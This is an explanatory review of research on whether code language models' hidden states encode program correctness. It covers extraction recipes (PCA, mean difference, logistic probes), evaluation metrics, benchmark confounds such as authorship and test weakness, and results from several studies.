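# Is the Correctness Signal Inside Code Models a Property of the Model or of the Method That Extracts It?

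## What is a correctness signal inside a code model, and how is it extracted?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from task descriptions, one fragment at a time. The programs usually read well but often do not work. The probability that the model assigns to a program and the confidence it states when asked are both poor guides to whether the program works. Several research groups have therefore turned to the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a program. A correctness signal is a pattern in those numbers that differs between working and broken programs. Extracting one takes a procedure with many settings, and a signal that appears under one procedure might weaken or vanish under another.

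### One task and two programs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of Python problems for testing code models. Task 121 is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd values in even positions, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the function should return 12, because 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. Codex, the model evaluated in the paper, solved this task in about 17% of single attempts.

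*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) uses this task, HumanEval/121, as its running example and compares two programs. The first, which a language model wrote, loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`. That range starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so the program adds up the odd values in odd positions and returns 1 for 5, 8, 7, 1. The second is the canonical solution, the reference program that comes with the task. Its single line adds up the odd values in even positions and returns 12. CodeLlama 7B, an openly available code model, gave the first, incorrect program the higher probability.

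"Correct" here means that a program passes the task's tests, a fixed set of inputs with known answers. Chen and colleagues preferred this standard to textual similarity with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. But tests can miss errors. In the example, both programs return 3 for the list 3, 3, so the faulty loop would pass a test suite containing only that list.

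Benchmark tests sometimes pass incorrect programs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a program ChatGPT wrote to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its last step converts the sorted list into a set, which loses the order, yet it passed every HumanEval test for that task. When they expanded the benchmark's tests 80-fold and re-evaluated 26 models, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. They also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. These mistakes affect any method that learns correctness from test results, as well as the test-based evaluation of that method.

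### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the hidden state. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector is typically a few thousand numbers long. A 60-token program in a 32-layer model yields 60 × 33 = 1,980 hidden states, because the starting layer, where the model first turns tokens into numbers, also counts.

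The model produces a hidden state for each token, so representing a program as one vector requires selecting or combining these states. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the states on the first line of a program cannot reflect a bug on the fourth. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, name two common read-out locations: the last token, whose state can draw on everything before it, and the average over all the program's tokens.

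A probe is a simple readout that predicts some property of the input from hidden states. The probes in both studies by Ribeiro and his co-workers consist of a single direction, that is, a vector *v* with as many entries as a hidden state *h*. A program's score is the projection of its hidden state onto that direction:

score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

The numerator is the dot product (the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products), and the denominator is the length of *v*. A hidden state scores higher the further it lies along the direction.

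### One extraction, step by step

The procedure comes from representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed in *Representation Engineering* for concepts such as truthfulness and utility. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues applied the procedure to code, for example in their work on HumanEval.

They first built contrast pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. The canonical solution was the correct program. To get incorrect ones, they had three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-1B and Granite-3.3-2B) each write ten programs per task, and kept the 151 tasks with at least three failures. They split those tasks into 15 for fitting, 15 for validation and 121 for testing, and repeated the split ten times with different tasks in each part. For fitting, they paired each canonical solution with one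 randomly chosen failing attempt.

The model under study next processes every program in the fitting set, together with the task description. The prompt contains no label and does not mention correctness. The researchers run each prompt through the model's layers once, without generating any text, and keep the last token's hidden state at each layer.

At each layer, subtracting the incorrect program's hidden state from the correct one's gives one difference vector per pair, 15 in all, which must then be combined into one direction. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the axis along which the differences vary most. PCA leaves the sign of the direction undetermined, so they set it by checking at which end of the axis most of the correct programs fell. A simpler method is to average the difference vectors, which gives the mean difference.

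As a toy example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The correct programs in two pairs have the hidden states (4, 5) and (5, 7), and their incorrect partners have (1, 2) and (2, 2). The differences are (3, 3) and (3, 5), and their average is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If two new programs have the hidden states (6, 3) and (3, 4), their scores are (18 + 12) / 5 = 6 and (9 + 16) / 5 = 5, so the first ranks higher.

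Fitting produces a direction for every layer, but the most informative layer isn't known beforehand. The validation tasks are used to select the layer whose direction most often ranks the correct program above the incorrect one. Fifteen validation pairs allow only 16 different results, so ties between layers are hard to avoid. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues choose the deepest of the tied layers.

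Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues apply the direction to the test tasks only at this stage, and they change the prompt for it. The new prompt opens with a request to "consider the amount of correctness" in what follows and breaks off where the model would have to state that amount. Each candidate program gets its own prompt and score. The score has no threshold for correctness, so a 6 means only that a program ranks above a candidate with a 5.

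Fitting and validation together took 3.75 seconds on average, so variations are quick to try. The researchers chose which programs to contrast, how to word the prompt, which token and layer to read, and how to compute the direction. Together these choices form the recipe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) expresses a probe's performance as a function of the probe, its dataset and the model, so an accuracy figure cannot be attributed to the model alone.

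### Measuring how good a direction is

Pairwise accuracy is the share of same-task pairs in which the correct program gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

Selection accuracy is a harder test. It is the share of tasks on which the direction scores the one correct program above all three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. If the correct program scores 2.1 and the others score 1.4, 0.3 and 2.6, the correct program wins two of its three pairwise comparisons, but the task counts as a failure. Studies report two versions of this number. For one, researchers choose the layer in advance using validation tasks. For the other, they choose the layer that does best on the test tasks, which gives an upper bound that users can't count on reaching.

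The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where the two may come from different tasks. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the correct program scores 5 and the incorrect one 4 on one task, and the scores on another task are 2 and 1. The correct program scores higher on each task, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the AUC is 0.75, because it also compares programs across tasks, and in one of the four possible comparisons the correct program scores lower (2 against 4).

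The AUC can also overstate how well a direction identifies correct programs within a task. For example, an easy task might have three correct programs and one incorrect, all scoring 2, while a hard task has one correct program and three incorrect, all scoring 1. These scores track only how easy each task is, yet the AUC, with ties counting half, is again 0.75. An AUC and a selection accuracy from different studies therefore do not measure the same thing.

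### The benchmarks

Four collections of programming tasks recur in this work. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, most of them small exercises in algorithms, language comprehension and simple mathematics. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks whose solutions call external libraries such as numpy and pandas. MBPP+ consists of beginners' exercises. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025) describes it as a hand-verified subset of MBPP, a crowd-sourced set of roughly 1,000 Python problems, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that it has 35 times as many tests as the original. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and records each one's release date, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

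Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report that the average reference solution is 121 characters long in MBPP+, 181 in HumanEval and 426 in BigCodeBench. The dates in LiveCodeBench matter because they help show whether a canonical solution could have been in a model's training text. If it was, the model's hidden states could reflect familiarity as well as correctness. Older benchmarks offer no easy way to check for this.

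### Three meanings of "the model represents correctness"

In the modest sense, a code model contains a correctness signal if some probe, given the model's hidden states, separates correct from incorrect programs better than chance on tasks outside the probe's fitting set. The input already contains the task and the program, which together determine whether the program is correct, so a successful probe shows only that the information is in a form that a simple readout can use. Even that conclusion needs a check, because a probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Belinkov recounts work in which researchers detected such memorisation by fitting the same probes to random labels. The modest claim allows accuracy to vary widely between extraction recipes, and it still holds if one recipe performs at chance, provided that others succeed.

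A stronger claim is that a single stable direction encodes correctness. If so, different contrast pairs and fitting methods should produce vectors that point nearly the same way at a given layer and read-out location, and a direction found on one benchmark should also rank the programs in another. Vectors from different layers or read-out locations need not match, because every layer transforms its input, but they should still rank the programs in much the same order. Researchers have long debated the equivalent claim about true and false statements. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues cite one study that reports a nearly universal boundary between true and false statements, another that finds such directions generalize unevenly, and a third that treats truthfulness as a matter of degree.

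Finally, the phrase can mean that the model uses the information when it writes or judges a program. Probe accuracy cannot establish this, because a probe only reads hidden states and does not change the computation. Zou and colleagues class such readings as evidence of correlation and list three kinds of experiment that go further: strengthening or suppressing the pattern to see whether behaviour changes, removing it to measure what the model can no longer do, and restoring it after removal to see whether the ability returns. Steering means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. If the model uses correctness information, the effect of steering should vary with the recipe, according to how much each recipe's direction overlaps with what the model uses. The direction with the best selection accuracy need not have the largest effect. Zou and colleagues also caution that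 a representation that is good for reading may not be good for control.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. If a single stable direction encodes correctness, then correctness can be decoded, but the model might not use it. A model could also use correctness information that is spread over many directions, with a few for off-by-one errors and others for misused libraries. Two extraction methods could then both be accurate but find different vectors.

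## What did the first studies of code correctness find?

Three early studies found that hidden states carry information about whether code passes its tests. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used it to pick the correct program from several candidates for the same task. Another study used it to label a model's own programs as passing or failing, and the third used it to predict success before the model had written anything.

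### Choosing one program out of four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues released their study in December 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2026. They studied four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Mistral is a general-purpose model, and the other three, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama, specialise in code.

Each test question combined the canonical solution with three failing attempts. For the 151 HumanEval tasks, the failing attempts came from small models. Because BigCodeBench is harder, the researchers used existing solutions to its tasks by three much stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had only one solution per model, so they kept the 457 of 1,140 tasks that all three models had failed. They split these tasks ten times in the same proportions as the HumanEval tasks, with roughly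 46 for fitting, 46 for validation and 367 for testing.

The method was the same for both benchmarks. It extracted a PCA direction from the last token, using prompts with a neutral framing (only the task and the program) to fit the direction and prompts with a concept framing (which asks about correctness) to test it.

They compared this direction with two kinds of evidence from the model's output, token likelihood and stated confidence. Token likelihood is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a program's tokens. To measure stated confidence, they either asked the model to rate a program's correctness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", or asked it whether the program was correct and used the probability of the answer "True" as the score.

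The table gives selection accuracy in percent, followed by ± the standard deviation over the ten splits. It shows only the better of the two stated-confidence scores. The last column gives the best-layer upper bound.

| Benchmark | Model | Token likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction | Direction, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 ± 10.6 | 57.9 |
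| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 ± 3.8 | 57.1 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 ± 6.2 | 55.0 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 ± 5.1 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 ± 7.0 | 53.8 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 ± 8.3 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 ± 6.4 | 52.7 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 ± 8.3 | 56.5 |

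The direction beat every baseline in all eight rows, and each difference was statistically significant. On BigCodeBench it chose a correct program just over half the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The published gains on HumanEval are slightly high. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report improvements of 8.7 to 26.2 percentage points over the strongest baseline, but for Qwen and OpenCoder they use the result from a direction fitted on a separate set of model-written tasks, which happened to score higher than the direction fitted on HumanEval. The directions fitted on HumanEval, shown in the table, beat the better of token likelihood and stated confidence by 7.5 to 23.9 points.

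Results from stated confidence varied widely with the benchmark and the question format. Qwen picked the correct program on 41.1% of BigCodeBench tasks but only about 7% of HumanEval tasks. Mistral scored 40.6% on HumanEval when it used the seven-step scale and 15.3% when it answered true or false. So a model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers extract it, and a different question might have produced a stronger baseline.

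### Why token likelihood did worse than guessing

On BigCodeBench, token likelihood picked the correct program only about 5% of the time. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues attribute the higher scores on HumanEval to that benchmark's lower difficulty, but difficulty alone can't explain a score of 5%. If likelihood were unrelated to correctness, the most likely program would still be correct about a quarter of the time. To score much lower than that, the model must consistently assign higher likelihood to incorrect programs.

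One likely reason is that the correct program always came from the benchmark and the three incorrect ones always came from language models, which tend to find machine-written code more predictable. *Between Lines of Code* (2024) reports an average log-probability per token of −0.83 for machine-written code and −1.66 for human-written code. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical token probabilities of about 44% and 19%. The gap was widest for whitespace and comments, which are largely matters of style. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) explains that some tools for detecting machine-written code rely on this difference in predictability.

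Human code is not always less predictable than machine code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) measured predictability with simple statistical models of short token sequences and found that the ranking of human and machine authors varied with the programming language and the machine author. Human code was the least predictable in all three languages only after the researchers removed the effect of naming choices.

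The researchers probably made the problem worse by keeping only BigCodeBench tasks that three strong models had failed. This made a language model's usual answer likely to be wrong and nearly guaranteed that the correct program would be an unusual one.

HumanEval's failing attempts were less typical of model output because small models generated them at temperature 1, which makes the choice of tokens more random. In *Between Lines of Code*, higher temperature made machine-written code harder to recognise. CodeLlama 7B's token likelihoods separated its own programs from human ones in one dataset with an AUC of 0.89 at temperature 0.2, but only 0.65 at temperature 1. This fits the likelihood scores of 21 to 37% on HumanEval, which are much closer to guessing.

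A method could therefore beat random guessing on the BigCodeBench questions without assessing correctness. For example, it could discard the program with the highest likelihood and guess among the other three. The correct program would be among those three about 95% of the time, so the method would succeed on about 32% of tasks. Choosing the least likely program would work even better if that program is usually the correct one. The direction's accuracy of 50 to 56% is well above 32%, but part of its advantage over guessing could come from detecting which program a language model did not write.

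The comparison with likelihood is also weaker evidence than it looks. On BigCodeBench, likelihood scores 5% and guessing scores 25%, so likelihood is easy to beat and guessing is the more useful baseline.

### How much the accuracy varied between splits

Mistral's accuracy on BigCodeBench had a standard deviation of 10.6 points over the ten splits, so accuracies of about 40% and 62% were both within one standard deviation of the mean. The limited number of test tasks explains little of this variation, because sampling error is about 2.6 points with 367 tasks and an accuracy near 50%. The ten test sets also overlapped heavily, which should reduce the variation further. Most of the variation must come from differences in the tasks used to fit the direction and choose the layer.

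The choice of layer seems to matter a lot. With the best layer for each test set, Mistral's standard deviation fell from 10.6 to 4.5 points. For OpenCoder on HumanEval, it fell from 8.3 to 3.1, and average accuracy rose by 12.5 points. In these cases, a useful direction existed at some layer, but 15 or 46 validation pairs were often not enough to identify it. For Mistral on HumanEval, however, the standard deviation stayed at about 7 points even with the best layer.

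The averages may be fragile too. In their 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues report reproducing the published accuracies as a check, but their main results for the same recipe on BigCodeBench are 39.6 to 42.7%, about 8 to 17 points below the original figures. One possible reason is prompt formatting. The 2025 code joined the task and the program into plain text, while the follow-up used structured prompts, including the models' chat format for the neutral framing.

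### Learning from a model's own passes and failures

An earlier study, *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025), avoided the difference in authorship by using correct and incorrect examples that the same model had written. It had each of five code models write ten programs per task and used the benchmark's tests to label them. CodeLlama 7B, for instance, produced 644 passing and 996 failing programs on HumanEval.

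Their system, Openia, reads the hidden state of the last token the model generates, normally at the last layer. It passes this vector to a small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which labels the program correct or incorrect. Openia can therefore classify a single program, unlike a direction that only ranks candidates.

Trained on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and tested on the rest, Openia labelled 73 to 79% of programs correctly, depending on the model. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on descriptions of the finished program from CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two models that read only the code. For the DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama models, Openia was 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the better of these two networks. Much of what Openia predicts can therefore be predicted from the program's text alone.

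Openia did less well when Bui and colleagues trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where its accuracy was 56 to 69%. For some models, labelling every program correct would have been more accurate. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved HumanEval tasks in 1,294 of its 1,640 attempts, so this baseline would be right 79% of the time, compared with 65% for Openia. For Magicoder, the baseline would be right 73% of the time, compared with 56% for Openia.

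Class imbalance also affects the results on DevEval, a benchmark of 1,825 tasks set inside existing software projects. Openia's accuracy was 75 to 86%, but between 75 and 88% of the programs were incorrect, so a system that always answered "incorrect" would have done about as well. Openia's advantage is clearer in the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. For CodeLlama 7B, Openia's F1-score was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the better text-based classifier.

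Bui and colleagues also asked o4-mini, a separate reasoning model, to judge the programs. On HumanEval it was right 93 to 97% of the time, much more often than Openia. On the held-out tasks in the first test, o4-mini's accuracy was 75 to 86%, and Openia was more accurate for two of the five models. When the code models judged their own programs, they often called incorrect ones correct.

Results also varied with the layer and token. On standalone tasks, the best layer was 16 for CodeLlama 7B, 20 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 28 for Magicoder. At CodeLlama's last layer, the F1-score ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 depending on the token.

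Giving all the programs the same author prevents a classifier from succeeding by telling authors apart. But Openia's tests pool programs from many tasks, so a classifier could still do well just by recognising hard tasks. The four-program test rules this out because all the candidates answer the same task.

One experiment by Bui and colleagues comes closer to such a test. They generated several programs per task, kept the one with the highest Openia score and counted how often it passed. On held-out tasks, this raised the success rate from 51 to 57% for CodeLlama 7B, from 63 to 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 69 to 73% for Magicoder. So Openia helps to choose between programs for the same task, but the gains are modest.

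### Forecasting success before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a model's hidden states predict success before it writes the first token. The study used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model's first attempt passed on 178 tasks (40%).

For each task, Di Cicco recorded the hidden state of the last token in the prompt and labelled it with the result of that first attempt. He used PCA only to compress the vectors, keeping 95% of their variance. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the compressed vector, then predicted whether the attempt would pass. He repeated the procedure on 50 random splits and each time chose the layer using only the training tasks.

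The average AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the hidden states left most of the signal. The choice of layer made little difference within the tested range, 29 to 36.

The margin of error was only 0.008, but it measures the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. It gives little indication of how the AUC would change with new tasks, and none of how it would change with other models.

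This result concerns a different target from the four-program test. Codex solved HumanEval/121, the task about odd values in even positions, in about 17% of its attempts. Someone who knew only this rate could predict failure every time and be right about 83% of the time, but couldn't tell which attempts had worked. Likewise, Di Cicco's probe gives one score per prompt, so four programs for the same task would all get the same score, and picking one would be a guess.

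A finished program's correctness depends only on the program and the task, but whether a model will succeed also depends on that model's ability, so the right forecast for the same prompt can differ between models. A forecast can help decide whether to use a stronger model or ask a person, while choosing between candidate programs requires a judgment about each one.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly from judging whether a completed statement is true. In six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they fitted a mean difference on the last token of trivia questions. This difference also predicted success on questions about cities and birth years, but failed on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

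They also used a separate model to turn each question's text into a numerical summary, and trained a classifier on these summaries. On trivia questions, this classifier predicted success slightly better than the hidden states did, but it transferred less well to most of the other datasets. So some predictions don't require the answering model's hidden states. Di Cicco compared his probe only with prompt length, so the problem statements alone might also be enough to predict many of Qwen3-4B's failures.

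Openia uses the hidden state of the last generated token, which can draw on both the prompt and the program. Its score may therefore combine a forecast based on the prompt with a judgment of the program, and its accuracy on pooled programs does not show how much each contributes.

### What the researchers claimed and left open

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues conclude that language models "encode meaningful internal representations of code correctness". The selection results show that a simple direction can often separate the canonical solution from failing attempts, but the evidence was more mixed when each model ranked its own programs. Directions fitted on other sources of programs were usually less accurate.

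The researchers acknowledge that the example programs and the layer can affect the direction they extract. They used the original representation-engineering setup for consistency with earlier work, and did not test whether another construction method or read-out location would do better. They also warn that failing attempts written by language models could introduce bias, which they tried to reduce by using several models. But even with several models, the method still contrasts model-written code with the benchmark's own solution.

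Bui and colleagues argue that Openia captures the model's reasoning process and basic programming principles, partly because it outperforms classifiers that read only the finished code. That advantage could also mean that the larger code models produce more informative descriptions of a program than CodeBERT and CodeT5+ do. Di Cicco claims only that some of the signal remains after he controls for prompt length.

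Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether their signal exists because the model deeply understands the code's logic or because it has learned superficial patterns that tend to accompany correct code. Their selection test can't settle this, because the correct program in every question was also the only one that came from the benchmark.

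## Why can two recipes find different directions, and does the difference matter?

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used one method, PCA, to turn their contrast pairs into a direction. Another standard method could have produced a nearly perpendicular direction from the same hidden states. This can happen even if the model contains a strong and stable correctness signal, because each method optimises a different quantity. The two directions might track different properties of a program, or they might select almost the same programs.

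### The mean difference and PCA

Take *n* contrast pairs at one layer and one read-out location. In pair *i*, the correct program has the hidden state *h*ᵢ⁺ and the incorrect one has *h*ᵢ⁻, so their difference is *d*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻. The mean difference, *m*, is the average of these vectors:

*m* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Averaging the differences between paired correct and incorrect programs keeps everything that correct programs have more of on average, even if it is unrelated to correctness. Differences that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others cancel out.

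PCA starts from the same differences. In the version that Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues define for code, the first step is centring, which means subtracting *m* from every difference. PCA then finds the vector *v* of length 1 along which the centred differences vary most:

choose *v* to maximise the sum over all pairs of ((*d*ᵢ − *m*) · *v*)²

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues describe the choice between PCA and the mean difference as a trade-off. PCA isolates correctness if correctness causes most of the variation, but loses it if something else, such as length or formatting, varies more. The mean difference keeps correctness but mixes it with every other property that consistently differs between the two classes.

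Centring sharpens this trade-off because it subtracts the mean difference. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) illustrates the problem with an ideal case in which every pair has the same difference. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but PCA can't find a direction because centring reduces every difference to zero.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference *m* is optimal for one steering task, in which the same vector *v* is added to every incorrect program's hidden state to move it toward that of its correct partner. The average squared error ‖*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻ − *v*‖² is smallest when *v* = *m*, since its derivative is zero only at the average of the differences. The theorem does not show that *m* is the best direction for ranking programs, because ranking also depends on how widely the scores scatter.

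### When PCA returns length

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. In four contrast pairs, the correct program's state minus the incorrect program's is (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The correct program is 1 higher on correctness in every pair, but it is longer in two pairs and shorter in the other two.

The mean difference is (1, 0), which lies entirely along the correctness axis. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so the only remaining variation is in length and PCA returns (0, 1). Choosing the sign afterwards doesn't help, because the correct program scores higher in two pairs and lower in two whichever way the axis points.

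PCA misses correctness here because the correctness gap is the same in every pair. Swapping the order of subtraction in some pairs makes the gap vary. If we compute the second and fourth differences as incorrect minus correct, they become (−1, 0.5), so the four differences alternate between (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Their average is (0, 0.5), and centring leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). PCA now returns a direction that lies entirely along the correctness axis, although the eight programs are the same.

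The order within pairs is therefore part of the recipe. Zou and colleagues mix the order in their description of representation engineering. For functions, such as honesty, they reverse the sign of every second difference. For concepts, they pair examples at random and without labels by default, so neither class should consistently come first.

Their software is harder to judge from an adapted copy, panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024). This file centres its input before PCA and looks up which example in each pair is positive when it sets the sign. That lookup would be unnecessary if the positive example always came first, which suggests that the order can vary. But another part of the program prepares the pairs, so this file does not show whether the software shuffles them.

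In the code studies, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues specify centring in their definition of PCA, but not the order of the programs within a pair. Without knowing the order, we can't tell whether the toy failure affected the 2025 results. Those results don't rule out a fixed order, because even then PCA can find a useful direction if the size of the correctness gap varies enough from pair to pair.

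A variant in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, makes the order irrelevant. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and runs PCA on all the resulting vectors. Each difference *d*ᵢ then contributes two vectors, +*d*ᵢ/2 and −*d*ᵢ/2, whose average is zero, so centring removes nothing. In the example, the variance is 0.25 along the correctness axis and 0.0625 along the length axis, so this variant returns the correctness axis.

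The order also affects how to read Im and Li's experiments. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, and the mean difference gave higher accuracy than PCA on all seven. The margin ranged from 6 percentage points for wealth-seeking (62% against 56%) to 48 for self-awareness (80% against 32%). When they projected hidden states for one behaviour, willingness to accept correction, onto each direction, the mean difference separated the two classes, while the PCA direction was nearly perpendicular to the axis that separated them. Their formula for PCA subtracts the negative example from the positive one in every pair. If their software did the same, mixing the order across pairs might have narrowed the gap.

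### When the mean difference is mostly length

Now suppose the correct program is longer in every pair, and the differences are (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 3). The mean difference is (1, 2), which includes correctness but has a length component twice as large.

This direction ranks all four fitting pairs correctly, so its weakness only appears on new programs. If a new correct program is one unit shorter than its incorrect partner, their difference is (1, −1). The gap between their scores is then (1 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / √5 = −0.45, so the incorrect program scores higher. This happens whenever the correct program is shorter by more than half a unit.

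PCA does no better. With a fixed order, centring leaves variation only in length, so PCA returns (0, 1). The midpoint variant returns about (0.41, 0.91), which has a slightly larger length component than the mean difference scaled to the same size, (0.45, 0.89). Changing the formula can stop PCA from discarding a constant correctness gap, but it can't correct for pairs in which the correct program is always longer.

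The 2025 study could resemble this example because it contrasts benchmark solutions with model-written programs. Any consistent difference in style between the two sources would be included in the mean difference along with correctness.

### Probes that correct for spread

Neither method accounts for how much each property varies among programs of the same class. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network that generates particle-physics data, describes how this affects the mean difference, which optimises only the average response. Responses in individual pairs can therefore be large as long as they cancel out.

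A covariance-corrected probe takes this scatter into account. Let *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ be the average hidden states of correct and incorrect programs. Let *S* be the within-class covariance, a table of how much each number in the hidden state varies among programs of the same class and how the numbers vary together. The direction is

*v* = *S*⁻¹(*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻)

If the numbers vary independently, this formula divides each entry of the mean difference by that entry's variance. A small gap that is nearly the same from program to program gets a large weight, and a large gap that varies widely gets a small one. The formula gives the direction used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It offers no special protection against confounds. If every canonical solution shared a small formatting feature that failing attempts lacked, the formula would amplify that feature because it is so consistent.

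The correction also needs much more data. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has a covariance table with about 8.4 million distinct entries. Fifteen contrast pairs supply only 30 hidden states, which can vary in at most 28 independent directions once the two class averages are subtracted. The table then has no inverse, so researchers have to add a small constant to the variances before inverting it. The size of that constant is another setting in the recipe that affects the direction.

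Logistic regression reaches a direction by trial and improvement. It predicts that a program is correct with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

and adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until the labels in the fitting set become as probable as possible. Usually it also penalises large weights. Im and Li show that when *w* starts at zero and there are equally many examples of each class, the first step points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps respond most to the examples that the probe still gets wrong, so the direction can move away, especially when there are few of them.

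The direction that logistic regression finds therefore depends on the penalty and on when training stops. A very strong penalty keeps the direction of the weights close to the mean difference. With a weak penalty, plenty of data and two bell-shaped classes with the same covariance, the weights approach the covariance-corrected direction. Two studies that both report "a logistic probe" may have found different directions between these two.

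Preprocessing can also blur the boundary between methods. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a comparison of several of these methods, first standardises the hidden states, which rescales every number to have the same spread. A mean difference computed on standardised data divides by the spread twice, once during fitting and once during scoring, which makes it a covariance-corrected probe that ignores how the numbers vary together. So readers need to know the preprocessing, as well as the name "mean difference", to fully identify the method.

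### What the prompt, token and layer make available

A construction method can only use differences that are present in the hidden states, and the rest of the recipe determines which differences are present.

With the neutral framing, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the program. With the function framing, they also differ in the instruction, which asks for a correct implementation before the correct program and an incorrect one before the incorrect program. The hidden states can therefore reflect the instruction as well as the program. If the instruction has a similar effect in every pair, the mean difference keeps that effect in full. Centred PCA removes it when the order within pairs is fixed. When the order is mixed, the effect changes sign between pairs, and the direction PCA returns may reflect little else.

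Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that differences between prompts can share a large common component. They contrasted six pairs of framings, such as telling a model that its answer would be scored versus telling it that a friend was asking casually. A single axis accounted for 68 to 97% of the variance in the mean differences. They attribute this axis to a general signal that the prompt has been modified. But both prompts in each pair included a framing, so the axis could instead reflect a shared contrast between formal and casual wording. Under either explanation, a direction fitted to prompts with different instructions may reflect the instructions more than the programs.

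Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues never use the function framing during testing because it would reveal the label. All candidates for a task get the same wording. If a new framing shifts every candidate's hidden state by the same amount, all their scores change equally and the ranking stays the same. This is why a direction fitted with the neutral framing can work with the concept framing, as it did in the 2025 study. It will fail if the question about correctness changes how the model represents the differences between programs.

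The choice of which hidden states to read affects how much of a bug is visible. Suppose a program has 60 tokens and the bug is at token 40. Only the last 21 hidden states can reflect the bug, so averaging over the program dilutes its effect with the 39 states before it. Reading only the last token avoids this dilution, but that token's hidden state is also used to predict what comes next. Under the concept framing, the last token belongs to the unfinished sentence "The amount of correctness in the code is". An average over the program's tokens cannot reflect that sentence, because it comes after the program.

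In an experiment by Zou and colleagues, the choice of token changed how much a misleading suggestion affected the direction. They used the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to rank scenarios by happiness. When the prompt included a user's misleading suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token for the word "happiness".

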